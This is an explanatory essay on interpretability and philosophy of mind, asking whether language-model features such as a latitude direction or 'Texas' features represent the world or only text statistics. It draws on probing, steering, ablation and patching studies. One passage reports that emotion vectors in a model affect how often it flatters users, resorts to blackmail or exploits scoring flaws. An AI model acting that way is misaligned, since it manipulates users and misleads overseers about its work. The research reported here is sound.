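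These arguments show that a model could encode more than co-occurrence, and a small model called Othello-GPT is evidence that one does. In the board game Othello, a move is legal only if it traps some of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues trained the model on millions of lists of moves such as "E6", without describing the rules or the board. Yetman reports that up to 99.99 per cent of the model's moves were legal. When the researchers retrained it on data that left out a quarter of the possible games, 99.98 per cent of its moves in ordinary games were still legal.

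Yetman uses this result to argue against the view that language models are look-up tables, which store each input with its output. A table of games would have no entry for positions from the missing quarter, just as a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12. The result also counts against the co-occurrence claim, because whether a move is legal depends on the whole position. Goldstein and Levinstein report that probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank from the activations, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent.

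It weakens the text-only claim much less. Goldstein and Levinstein concede that the rules of Othello are essentially a language in which some moves are grammatical and others are not, so the board could count as part of the structure of the text. They also mention evidence that the model computes moves from positions using thousands of narrow rules instead of a few general ones.

An experiment by Shai and colleagues, which Goldstein and Levinstein also describe, comes closer to the text-only claim. The researchers trained transformers on token sequences generated by processes whose hidden states affected which tokens appeared but were never tokens themselves. The models' activations formed a geometric arrangement that matched the probabilities an ideal observer would give to each hidden state. This is good evidence that prediction can lead a model to encode the causes of its data. But the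 ideal observer works out those probabilities from the tokens alone, so a sceptic can describe the same activations as an efficient summary of the text so far.

Tests with colours leave a similar gap. Patel and Pavlick gave a GPT-3 model sixty numerical colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and asked it to name colours from another part. The correct name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when the codes and names were paired at random. They then rotated all the pairs, so that every code had an unfamiliar name but the relations among the colours stayed the same. The model did about as well, at 36 per cent. Yetman infers that it had learned the structure of colour space and not just memorized pairs. But it could have learned that structure from how people use colour words, so the result does not show whether its states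 are about the colours or the words.

### Tests for representation, applied to latitude

Good performance alone cannot show that a system represents something. Yetman gives the example of a driver who reaches a school from an unfamiliar starting point. She may have a map, but she may also have tried every road, or have a habit of turning right that happens to lead there. Researchers therefore need to look inside the system and have some idea of what would count as a representation.

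Gurnee and Tegmark found that they could read the coordinates of cities and landmarks from the activations of Llama-2 models along particular directions. One of those directions might stand for latitude, or it might only reflect which words tend to accompany a city's name. Jacqueline Harding has proposed three criteria, which Yetman summarizes, for deciding whether activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

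**Information.** A probe can recover latitude from the latitude direction, so the direction carries information about it. This condition is easy to meet, since Yetman requires only that the mutual information be above zero, while expecting real representations to carry much more. Latitude also correlates with climate and language, so the same direction carries some information about those.

Correlations of this kind can make a probe's accuracy misleading. Levinstein and Herrmann trained probes on the activations of a LLaMA model to separate true statements from false ones, and the probes were right 72 to 97 per cent of the time. On negated versions of the statements, their accuracy fell sharply, sometimes below chance. The probes had probably detected a feature that only correlated with truth in the original statements. Williams and colleagues report that this criticism led Marks and Tegmark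 to build better datasets and to check that the directions they found affected the model's output.

Yetman replies that a state can represent something even if it carries only indirect information about it. Cells in the primary visual cortex respond to patterns on the retina, yet the brain processes their signals as information about objects. But this example depends on how the brain uses those signals, so it makes the test of use more important.

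Chen and colleagues pushed the activations of two older language models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo, towards or away from the values that a probe associated with a city's true coordinates. They then had the models complete sentences about which country the city was in. Williams (2025) reports in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that pushing away from the true location made the models much less accurate, while pushing towards it made them slightly more accurate. The slight improvement is arguably the better evidence that the models use the location information, because a push that merely disrupted them would not have helped.

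How a system uses a state also narrows down what the state represents. Yetman argues that a map of Toronto carries information about the ink available where it was printed but does not represent that ink, because the map's owner doesn't use the map for anything related to ink. Similarly, if pushing along the latitude direction changed a model's answers about countries but not its answers about weather, that would be a reason to say the direction represents location rather than climate.

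**Misrepresentation.** Suppose the direction gives a reading for Tokyo that would be correct for Sydney. This is an error only if the direction stands for latitude, rather than for whatever produces a given reading. Early theories based on information had trouble with this distinction. Fred Dretske held that a state carries the information that something is so only if the state makes it certain, which means such information cannot be false. To allow for error, he tied content to what a state indicates during a period of learning. Jerry Fodor argued that a painted mule can make people think of a zebra only because real zebras do, so the thought is about zebras and is mistaken when a mule causes it.

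Yetman drops the requirement because accuracy and success do not reliably go together. A driver who holds an accurate map upside down will keep getting lost, and a driver whose map is right only about the highways can do well by staying on them. These examples show that misrepresentation is a poor explanation of failure. They do not answer the older worry that it is unclear why something is a map of Toronto at all if nothing could count as its being wrong about Toronto.

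Ruth Millikan and Nicholas Shea use the function of a state or behaviour to determine what counts as an error. On Shea's account, as Williams describes it, a behaviour's successful outcomes are those that helped to establish it through natural selection, the individual's survival or learning from feedback. Frogs snap at small black flying things because those things have usually been flies, so a frog that catches a pellet has failed. Karen Neander, by contrast, holds that the corresponding states in toads represent small, dark, moving objects. Philosophers who agree that function matters can therefore disagree about whether an animal represents its prey or only how the prey looks. The dispute over whether a language model represents a city or only the use of its name has the same form.

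Goldstein and Levinstein think that training gives a model's states functions much as evolution does, because weights that reduce the model's errors persist. They see no reason it should matter that training changes weights in a chosen direction while mutation is random. Williams agrees that training can supply functions but argues that they depend on the kind of training. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and few people had heard, "Warsaw" would be a false answer but still the most probable continuation. Pretraining rewards probable text, so a model with only that training would not be making a mistake by its own standard if it answered "Warsaw". Training on human ratings rewards answers partly for being true, so a model trained this way can have the function of getting the facts right, although raters can reward only what they believe to be true.

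A model may have the overall function of predicting text and still contain parts that have the function of representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein note that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words in a physics textbook. Williams suggests that a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start from the actual capitals and then alter its answer, but adds that a pretrained model could just as well rely on statistical links between the names of countries and cities, without that intermediate step. Knowing the model's overall function is not enough to tell which method it uses.

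Another family of theories is based on structure, meaning the relations among many states. In a rat's hippocampus, cells that respond to neighbouring places tend to be active together, and the rat may use this pattern to plan routes. The activations for cities are likewise arranged much like a map. Williams stresses that such matches are easy to find. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not represent the asteroids.

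According to Williams, a match between the relations among a system's internal states and a structure outside the system gives those states content only if the system exploits the match. Later processing must respond to the relations, and the system's success must depend on how closely they match the outside structure. Some evidence suggests that models respond to such relations. Merullo and colleagues found that the vector a model added to turn "Poland" into "Warsaw" could also turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37 per cent of cases.

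Showing what success depends on is harder, because the statistics of language also reflect the world. Abdou and colleagues found a modest match between the activations for colour words and the arrangement of colours in human perception. Models might be exploiting that match, or they might be exploiting a match with the way people use words like "turquoise" and "navy", with the match to the colours themselves as a by-product.

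Williams proposes an experiment to separate these possibilities. Researchers would adjust a model's activations to fit the real structure more closely, separately adjust them to fit the linguistic structure more closely, and compare how much each change helped. This requires cases where the two structures differ. Texts may mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. They probably also mention London with New York more often than with Reykjavik, though Reykjavik is only about a third as far from London. Chen and colleagues carried out only half of this experiment, since they did not vary how closely the activations matched co-occurrence. They also measured whether answers were true, whereas Williams thinks models with only pretraining should be judged by how probable their outputs are.

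### How far these tests support representation

Goldstein and Levinstein survey five kinds of condition that philosophers have placed on representation: information, causal power, structure, function and a role in something like ordinary reasoning. They argue that language models satisfy all five and have robust internal representations, but leave open whether the models have beliefs and desires. Their survey is a strong reply to the view that standard theories rule out representation in language models. It gives weaker support to claims about what a particular state represents, because a state might satisfy different conditions with respect to different things. For example, the latitude direction could carry information about climate, match the structure of a map and have the function of predicting words. To show that it represents latitude, researchers would need to show that it satisfies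 the conditions of some complete theory with respect to latitude itself.

Yetman offers a more unified set of jointly sufficient conditions. A state represents something if it carries information about it, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Yetman holds that language models sometimes meet these conditions, and so rejects the view that they merely retrieve stored patterns. However, Yetman is explicitly neutral on whether models represent the wider world or only features of text.

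### Missing links to the world and to the evidence

The best-known argument for the text-only claim is a thought experiment by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which messages usually follow which, and eventually answers in place of one of them. It has never encountered a coconut, so Bender and Koller conclude that it cannot know what "coconut" means, however sensible its replies are. They think a language model trained only on text is in the same position.

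This argument is strongest if content requires direct contact with things, which Goldstein and Levinstein deny. A barometer reading can represent a coming storm because a fall in air pressure causes both, even though neither causes the other. The octopus could also form hypotheses about what produces the messages, much as scientists form hypotheses about things too small to see. Williams points out that it is difficult to build content out of such indirect links because people often write about things that are absent, fictional or false. The word "coconut" is therefore an unreliable sign of a nearby coconut. Whether the octopus represents coconuts depends on details that the story leaves out, such as whether it has internal states that are organized like the islanders' world and affect its replies.

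Kelly's *Beyond Pattern Matching* concerns a different missing link, the one between a particular statement and the evidence for it. It describes language models as systems that compress the structure of human knowledge, keeping patterns that recur across many texts but losing these links. A scientist who reports a measurement can cite the laboratory record. A model can learn what such reports look like and produce a convincing one that isn't connected to any measurement. Better prediction would make the imitation more convincing but, Kelly argues, would not restore the connection.

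This is a good reason not to treat a model's output as evidence in its own right, but it does not show that the model's states are about nothing. A person who has forgotten where they learned that Paris is the capital of France still has a belief about Paris. Kelly does not claim that it does, and rejects "pattern matching" as a full description of language models because it describes what training rewards, not the system that training produces. Kelly compares it to calling a river gravity acting on water, which is true but does not explain the river's course. Yetman likewise treats compression as a way models could form representations, not as an alternative to having them.

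The lost links could still matter for content about individuals. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that a photograph of an identical twin shows that twin and not the other, even though it resembles both equally. Causal theories explain this by the photographed twin's role in producing the picture. If a model has merged what it read about two people with the same name, nothing may make the resulting state about one rather than the other. This is less of a problem for the Golden Gate Bridge, which very many texts describe consistently.

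### Real patterns, deflationary accounts and fictionalism

Some philosophers think that a description can be correct without matching any single part of a system, an idea Daniel Dennett developed under the name "real patterns". Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, though they may never have thought about it, and probably no particular item in the brain is this belief. Yet describing people as having beliefs is an excellent way to predict what they do. Futrell and Mahowald apply the idea to grammar, holding that the structures linguists describe can be real, both in people and in language models, even if they correspond to no particular circuit.

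Ryan Nefdt and James Ladyman dispute this use of the idea. According to Futrell and Mahowald, Nefdt and Ladyman ask whether the patterns are in the language or in the head, and suggest that the account may be backwards. In Conway's Game of Life, a standard example of real patterns, simple rules for switching the cells of a grid on and off produce complicated moving shapes. Futrell and Mahowald see the reverse in language, where linguists use a simpler theory to describe a messy underlying process. They reply that belief is a better comparison than the Game of Life, since what goes on in the brain is also messy.

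That reply leaves open whether the patterns are in the text or in the model, which matters for the token-statistics reading. A regularity in how English texts describe cities might show up in the activations of any model that predicted those texts well. Chen and colleagues' experiment suggests that at least part of the pattern is in the model, because they changed the model's answers without changing the text. Even so, calling latitude a real pattern is a weaker claim than calling it a direction. The weaker claim requires only that "the model represents where cities are" predicts the model's behaviour well, whether or not a single direction is responsible.

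Deflationary accounts of content also weaken the claim. On these accounts, calling a direction a representation of latitude usefully summarizes what it does, but there is no deeper fact about what the direction is about. Harding's approach is somewhat deflationary because, as Williams notes, she is willing to stipulate the task that a model is performing instead of looking for one that is independent of human interpretation. Having some choice about the task gives researchers some choice about the content. Fictionalists go further and hold that statements about what a model represents are strictly false but useful, like a teacher's statement that a river "wants" to reach the sea.

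Deflationists and fictionalists both accept all the causal findings, so the experiments don't conflict with either view. But neither view makes every description equally good. If "latitude" predicts how pushing a model's activations along a direction will affect its answers about new cities, and "climate" does not, researchers have a reason to prefer "latitude". A deflationist can accept this, because some summaries are better than others. A fictionalist also has to explain why a false description predicts so well, and this challenge is a version of the no-miracles argument.

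### The argument that a model only predicts tokens

In debates about AI, "deflationism" often refers instead to the view that language models have no mental states at all, as it does in *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025). A common argument for this view is that a model only predicts the next token. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues distinguish two versions of the argument. In the first, mental states are superfluous because prediction already explains everything the model does. In the second, the model's training history rules out mental states. Bender and colleagues, for example, argue that text from a language model cannot express an intention to communicate, because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener.

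The superfluity version works only if the two explanations compete and the one in terms of prediction is better. Grzankowski and colleagues doubt both. Neurons explain what people do, but most philosophers do not conclude that people have no beliefs. Predicting the next token can also be a reasoning task, as with "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is". "It predicts tokens" is the simpler explanation, but it applies equally to anything a model might write, so we cannot use it to predict which tasks the model will fail. Such predictions do follow from the hypothesis that a model can keep track of what other people believe.

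They reply to the exclusion version that a model might learn to represent people's intentions while learning to predict what people write. Someone who denies this has to show that it has not happened, and also that the supposedly missing history is necessary for mental states, which is disputed even for humans and animals. They concede that the superfluity argument has force in some cases. When a model reports a conscious experience, the many descriptions of such experiences in its training data plausibly explain the report on their own.

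Their replies concern mental states, but they also apply to the content of features. A direction can represent latitude even if the model only predicts tokens, because the direction may be part of how the model predicts them. Saying that the model only predicts tokens also gives no reason to expect that pushing along that direction would change an answer about Tokyo. But a defender of the token-statistics reading can offer a more specific explanation, such as that the direction tracks which country names usually appear near a city's name. This explanation is a rival to the one about latitude, and it makes its own predictions. The replies to the general argument do not answer it, so researchers would need an experiment like the one Williams proposes to decide between the two.

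## Evidence from changing features: steering, removal and swapping

Two accounts of what a direction represents can predict the same activating prompts but different effects from changing its strength. Researchers can test the predicted effects because they can change any number in a running model. Steering increases the direction's strength, ablation removes the direction, and patching replaces its strength with its value on another prompt.

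### How the three interventions work

Suppose the model in the two-number example scores each candidate token by taking the dot product of the activation and that token's output vector, (1, 1) for "bridge" and (1, 0) for "apple". The activation h = (2, 1) then gives "bridge" a score of 3 and "apple" a score of 2. Softmax turns a difference in scores into a ratio of probabilities, so the odds of "bridge" over "apple" are e^(3 − 2), or about 2.7. Steering by 3d moves the activation to (3.8, 3.4). The scores become 7.2 and 3.8, and the odds rise to e^3.4, or about 30.

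The same push takes the activation (0, 2.5) to (1.8, 4.9) and the odds from about 12 to about 134. The two starting activations have no entry in common, yet the odds rise elevenfold each time. The multiple is exactly the same only because the scores are computed directly from the activation. In a real model, later layers transform the activation, so we need an experiment to find out whether a push has similar effects on different prompts.

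*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) describes how to ablate one latent of an SAE. The method computes the latents' strengths as usual, sets the chosen one to zero, converts the strengths back into an activation and runs the rest of the model. This amounts to subtracting the latent's direction multiplied by its strength. In the example, h has a strength of 2.0 along d, so ablation subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The odds of "bridge" fall to about 0.55, which makes "apple" more likely.

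For patching, researchers need another prompt. Suppose a text about orchards produces the activation (3, −1), with a strength of 1.0 along d. Copying the whole activation into the bridge prompt would lower the odds of "bridge" from 2.7 to about 0.37. Copying only the strength along d gives (1.4, 0.2) and odds of about 1.2. This narrower patch changes the difference between the two scores by 40 per cent as much as the full patch does. The rest of the full patch's effect comes from a difference between the prompts in some other direction.

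### Steering and removing single latents

In the best-known example of steering, from *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic's researchers held a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its highest recorded strength, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. Holding a latent at a chosen value is called clamping. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* describes a subtler case from the same study. Asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model normally answered "Walk", but it answered "Walk across the bridge" when the researchers clamped a latent for transit infrastructure at five times its maximum.

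Since a latent's label usually comes from the texts that activate it, steering is a separate check on that label. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports a replication with Llama 3.1, whose weights are public. Steering worked in basic cases, but the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength and the context, and latents with similar themes were difficult to tell apart. The famous demonstrations are good evidence that some latents have the effects their labels suggest, but poor evidence about latents in general.

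Liu and Deng tested removal more systematically. They used the weights alone to predict which token a latent would promote, then ablated the latent on the prompt that activated it most. For comparison, they ablated a second latent at the same position, matched in size, whose weights pointed to no coherent group of tokens. They did this for 100 latents per layer in two models. Removing the first latent had the larger effect on the predicted token in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs. The median change in that token's score was 0.8 to 7.1 points, depending on the layer, against 0.02 to 0.13 for the second latent. A change of 0.8 roughly doubles or halves a token's odds relative to a token whose score stays the same.

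The matched comparison makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect. But Liu and Deng chose the most favourable prompt for each latent, and only about a quarter of latents in the two Gemma models they studied had such a clear connection to particular output tokens. Latents that promote variants of one word are also the easiest to explain on the token-statistics reading.

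### Replacing Texas with California

An internal state that stands for something the prompt never mentions is harder to explain in that way. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it correctly completed with "Austin". The model might have memorized a similar sentence, or it might have reached the answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin.

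To find out, they trained a second network to replace the model's multi-layer perceptrons. It had 30 million features, only a few of which were active at once. They traced which features affected which others on this prompt, and grouped those with related meanings under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital" and "say a capital". This map suggested that "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to produce "Austin". Since the map described the replacement network, they then tested the map on the original model.

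Inhibiting the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left "say a capital" largely unchanged, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting the "capital" features weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" largely unchanged. When the researchers inhibited "say a capital", the model produced words that were not capitals. When they inhibited the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

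These results are strong evidence for a distinct intermediate step. A memorized sentence about Dallas would not explain why swapping in features from another prompt makes the model name the other state's capital, and a general disruption would not affect one group of features while leaving another unchanged. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model also uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so the intermediate step is only part of the explanation. Other swaps also worked, but features that stood for something other than a US state sometimes needed stronger steering.

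A second case from the same study shows that the timing of an intervention can matter. Given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model ended the second line with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers suppressed the features for "rabbit" and "habit" and added one for "green", which they had found in a different poem. This changed the probabilities for the last word only when they intervened at the line break. If steering worked just by forcing a word into the output, its failure at every other position would be surprising.

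Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they found planned words in about half the poems. The published cases are therefore a selected sample. Some of their checks could not have failed, because the technique holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so the direct effects before that layer must agree with the map. For this reason they put most weight on changes in the model's output, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

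### Emotion vectors and preferences

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, used steering to study emotion concepts. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, covering 100 topics. For each emotion, they averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards and subtracted the average for all the emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations on emotionally neutral texts varied most, since these were probably unrelated to emotion. This left one vector for each emotion word, such as "blissful" or "hostile".

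The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In the sentence "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", raising only the dose from a safe level to a dangerous one changed their readings.

The researchers then wrote descriptions of 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two activities in each of the 4,032 possible ordered pairs. They used its choices to calculate an Elo score for each activity, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. These scores correlated with the readings along some of the vectors, at 0.71 for "blissful" and −0.74 for "hostile", where 1 and −1 are perfect correlations.

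To test whether the vectors also influenced the choices, Sofroniew and colleagues steered the tokens describing only half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' Elo scores by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. By the usual Elo formula, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would win about 77 per cent of its comparisons after steering with "blissful" and 15 per cent after steering with "hostile". Across the 35 vectors they tested, the more closely a vector's readings had tracked the model's preferences, the more steering with it changed them, with a correlation of 0.85.

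That correlation is the most persuasive result, because measurements made without changing the model predicted the effects of changing it. It is weaker evidence for 35 separate states. Emotions differ in how pleasant they are, so a single direction from unpleasant to pleasant could produce most of the pattern if each vector contained a different amount of it.

Sofroniew and colleagues also report that the vectors affect how often the model flatters users, resorts to blackmail or exploits flaws in how a task is scored. They call these patterns "functional emotions" and stress that the patterns do not imply subjective experience. The results also do not establish what the vectors represent. People tend to choose what a text describes in joyful terms, so a model that had learned only how such texts continue might respond to steering in the same way.

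### Arguments from control to reality

In Plato's *Sophist*, one speaker suggests that anything with the power to affect something else, or to be affected by it, is real. By this standard, the "California" features are real if activating them changes the model's answer to "Sacramento". But the standard doesn't determine how to divide an activation into things with powers. Adding 2.4 times (0, 1) to h gives (2, 3.4), and the odds of "bridge" are again about 30. Adding any direction with a positive second entry would raise those odds to some extent, so infinitely many bridge features would be real.

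Ian Hacking set a more demanding standard in the 1980s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* defines entity realism as the view that scientists have good reason to believe in an unobservable entity when they know enough about its causes and effects to use it to intervene in something else. Sidzińska's *A Pragmatist Interpretation and Defense of Entity Realism* describes Hacking's main example, an electron gun called PEGGY II. Its builders used a few well-established facts about electrons to study weak neutral currents, a different phenomenon. Hacking thought the gun would keep working even if physicists had to radically revise their theory of electrons, so entity realists can believe in electrons without believing that the current theory is true. On Sidzińska's reading, being able to manipulate something is sufficient but not necessary for its reality.

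Hacking argued that by the time physicists use electrons as tools, they have already settled whether electrons exist. He did not think they infer it from a successful test. Most steering experiments have not reached that stage. Someone who clamps the bridge latent to see whether the model mentions bridges is still testing the latent's label. The emotion study comes closer, because Sofroniew and colleagues first checked what the vectors responded to and then used them to study preferences.

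One objection that Sidzińska discusses is that people can also manipulate things that are not real. The average temperature of a house is a possible example. Heating the kitchen raises the average, but the average is not a further thing in the house that warms people. A direction might likewise be a summary of many numbers. The average would have a role of its own if a thermostat responded to it and not to the temperature of any one room. For a direction, the question is whether later layers respond to that particular combination of numbers. Steering alone cannot show this, because it changes the individual numbers as well as the combination.

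The no-miracles argument starts from successful prediction instead. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that trained networks predict new data so well that it would be miraculous if their internal representations did not roughly correspond to things in the world. It also argues that if a researcher's explanation predicts the activations at every layer, and the representations it mentions pass Harding's three tests, it would be miraculous if the explanation did not roughly match what the model does. The paper concludes that researchers should be realists about features as variables in a model's computation, and that each model has a unique ideal explanation.

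A standard objection to such arguments is that they ignore base rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a medical test that detects every case of a disease but gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people. If 1 per cent of people have the disease, only about 9 per cent of those who test positive are ill. Similarly, suppose that correct explanations of a feature always pass an intervention test and wrong ones pass 10 per cent of the time. An explanation that passes has a 91 per cent chance of being correct if half of all proposed explanations are correct, but only about a 34 per cent chance if one in twenty is.

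Nobody has an independent way to find the base rate for scientific theories in general. Interpretability researchers are in a better position because they can build small networks with known features and count how often a method finds them. They can also apply the method to untrained networks to see how often it reports features that are not there. With these figures, the argument could support particular explanations, but it would not show that a model has only one good explanation, since two explanations can predict the same results.

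The step from successful prediction to representation is also open to doubt. *Explaining AI's successes* (2026) defends a more cautious version, in which an AI system's predictive success supports the existence of "quasi-representations", internal states that would count as representations if they were about something. This conclusion concerns the vehicles of representation, not their content, so someone who holds the token-statistics reading could accept it.

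### Abandoned units and particular activations

Many successful scientific theories had central entities that turned out not to exist. Entity realists can answer some of these cases. According to Sidzińska, they can point out that chemists never used phlogiston, the substance once thought to escape from burning things, to produce other phenomena.

This answer is less useful in interpretability. Williams and colleagues describe how many researchers have given up matching features to single neurons, even though they could manipulate neurons. These researchers rejected the idea that each neuron stands for one thing, but still accept that neurons exist. The existence of directions is equally secure, since any list of numbers has them. It is less certain that researchers have found the directions that matter, and Lindsey and colleagues call their notion of a feature "fuzzy" and still evolving.

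The austere nominalist has a different reply, which accepts all the experimental results. When the model answered "Sacramento", particular activations, stored as numbers in a computer's memory, caused that answer in a particular run. If causal power makes something real, those activations are real, but so far there is no need for a universal that several of them share.

A realist about universals can object that the same intervention has the same effect on different activations. In both toy cases, for example, adding 3d raised the odds of "bridge" elevenfold. The nominalist replies that a generalization about activations can cover both cases. Intervening on more activations would strengthen the evidence for the generalization, but it would not show that anything beyond the activations is involved.

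### Pushes that no prompt would produce

A more practical worry is that an intervention may show how a model behaves when disturbed rather than how it normally works. Clamping a latent at ten times the maximum strength it reaches on ordinary prompts puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. Later layers will respond in some way, but they were not trained on such activations.

Patching avoids extreme strengths by copying values from real prompts, but it can still produce an activation that no prompt would. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first is 2 on prompts about bridges and −2 on other prompts, and later layers don't use it. The second is 0 on every prompt, but a positive value would cause later layers to promote the output "bridge". A researcher tests the direction (0.71, 0.71), along which bridge prompts have a strength of about 1.4 and other prompts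 about −1.4. Copying the strength from a bridge prompt into another prompt changes the activation from (−2, 0) to (0, 2). The model then outputs "bridge", and the researcher concludes that it uses this direction to recognize bridges, although neither number affects the output in ordinary runs.

Testing the two numbers separately would expose the mistake, because patching the first would have no effect and the second never differs between real prompts. It is much harder to know which parts to separate in a model with thousands of numbers per activation.

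Changing a feature can also fail to affect behaviour even when the feature carries relevant information. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* describes a latent in the model Qwen3.6-27B that distinguished things the model knew about from things it did not. Given one random example of each, the latent ranked them correctly about 81 per cent of the time, but steering it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched its knowledge. The model may not use this latent to decide when to refuse, or other latents may carry the same information and compensate for the change. A null result is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a feature.

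### When a mapping can fit any network

Researchers often want to show that a model carries out a whole procedure, such as finding a city's state and then that state's capital. Causal abstraction makes this claim precise by mapping the model's activations to the steps of a proposed algorithm, so that "the state is Texas" corresponds to a particular set of activations. Researchers then swap part of an activation between prompts, make the corresponding swap in the algorithm, and check whether the model and the algorithm give the same answer. The proportion of matches is called interchange intervention accuracy. The Texas experiment is an informal test of this kind.

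Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that such tests are uninformative if the mapping between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complicated. Under fairly weak assumptions, any network can then match any algorithm perfectly. The assumptions include that different inputs always produce different activations and that activations in the layer can lead to every possible output. Roughly, an unrestricted mapping can identify the input from the activation, compute the algorithm's answer, and select an activation that makes the network output it, so the mapping itself carries out the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

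Sutter and colleagues showed experimentally that this can happen. One task was to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Using flexible mappings, they matched the algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy to language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing. They also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task.

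Researchers can avoid the problem by requiring the mapping to be linear, which roughly means that each step of the algorithm must correspond to fixed directions in the activations. But there is good evidence that models encode some concepts in other ways. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers who allow only linear mappings may miss real structure, while those who allow any mapping can find structure that isn't there. They know of no principled way to decide how complex a mapping to allow.

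Steering along a fixed direction is a linear intervention, so their proof does not make the steering results trivial. It also does not apply directly to the Texas swap, because nobody trained a flexible mapping to produce the right answer there. The proof does refute the general rule that a network carries out an algorithm whenever some mapping makes the swaps produce the right outputs. They also found that perfect accuracy required less complicated mappings as training progressed. A better rule might therefore count a mapping as evidence for the algorithm when it is simpler than the one required for an untrained network.

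### What each kind of evidence licenses

Joshi and colleagues sort these inferences using the causal ladder, a scheme by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung covers which things occur together, the middle rung covers the average effect of changing something, and the top rung covers what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify conclusions on a higher one. The table applies these distinctions to a model that refuses some requests.

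| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusals from a layer | Refusal can be read from that layer | Whether the model uses this information |
| Steering along a direction changes how often the model refuses | The direction is a handle for controlling refusal | Whether the model normally refuses by means of it |
| Ablating some components changes how often it refuses | Those components affect refusals on the tested prompts | Whether other components matter as much |
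| Patching some components produces refusals | Changing them is sufficient to shift the output on average | Whether they are necessary |

In one study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half the claims could be read as going beyond the evidence. Common examples were calling a group of components "the" circuit for a behaviour after a patching experiment, and saying that a model "encodes" a property.

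Joshi and colleagues place claims of necessity on the top rung because they concern what a model would have done on a specific prompt without a certain component. Researchers can run a model on the same prompt with and without the component, whereas doctors cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment. The strict placement is still justified because "without the component" has no single meaning. Researchers can set the component's output to zero, set it to its average or copy it from another prompt, and these changes can have different effects. A claim of necessity therefore has to specify which change it means and what stays fixed.

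Joshi and colleagues would want evidence of three things before concluding that a steering direction is a variable the model itself uses: that it works on new kinds of text, that it affects one concept without disturbing others, and that it combines correctly with the rest of the computation. The Texas swap is good evidence of the third, since the inserted state combined with the model's existing representation of the request for a capital. The emotion vectors provide evidence of the first, since they worked on prompts quite unlike the stories they came from. Neither study shows that its way of dividing up the activations is the only one that would meet these criteria.

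### Which of the three questions interventions answer

Interventions bear most directly on the vehicle question. The selective effects in the Dallas experiment and the dependence on timing in the couplet experiment are good evidence that language models contain distinct states with causal effects. The evidence that any such state has an exact boundary is weaker, because neighbouring or overlapping directions often have similar effects.

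Interventions can also narrow down what an internal state represents. If the "Texas" features had stood only for Dallas, replacing them should not have changed which state's capital the model named. The swap also meets one version of Harding's requirement that a representation can be mistaken. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* states that version as a requirement that patching can make a model treat an input as having a property it lacks. After the swap, the model treated Dallas as if it were in California. But this is an error about geography only if the features are about places. If they are about how texts with the word "Texas" continue, the error is treating one kind of text as another. Williams's proposed experiment, also an intervention, is designed to separate these two possibilities.

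No comparable experiment exists for the question of universals. A researcher can show that many activations with the same strength along a direction have the same effect on the output, but realists and nominalists both have to explain that result.

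## Evidence from the same feature across different prompts and languages

A counter for the token "small" would respond to "small" and ignore the French "petit". If one internal state responds to both words, and also to descriptions that contain neither, it cannot be a count of any particular token. Someone who favors the token-statistics view can reply that the state responds to a list of tokens that the model treats alike because they appear in similar contexts. Researchers test this reply by varying wording and meaning separately. A state that tracks meaning should stay active when only the wording changes and turn off when only the meaning changes.

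### One sentence in two alphabets

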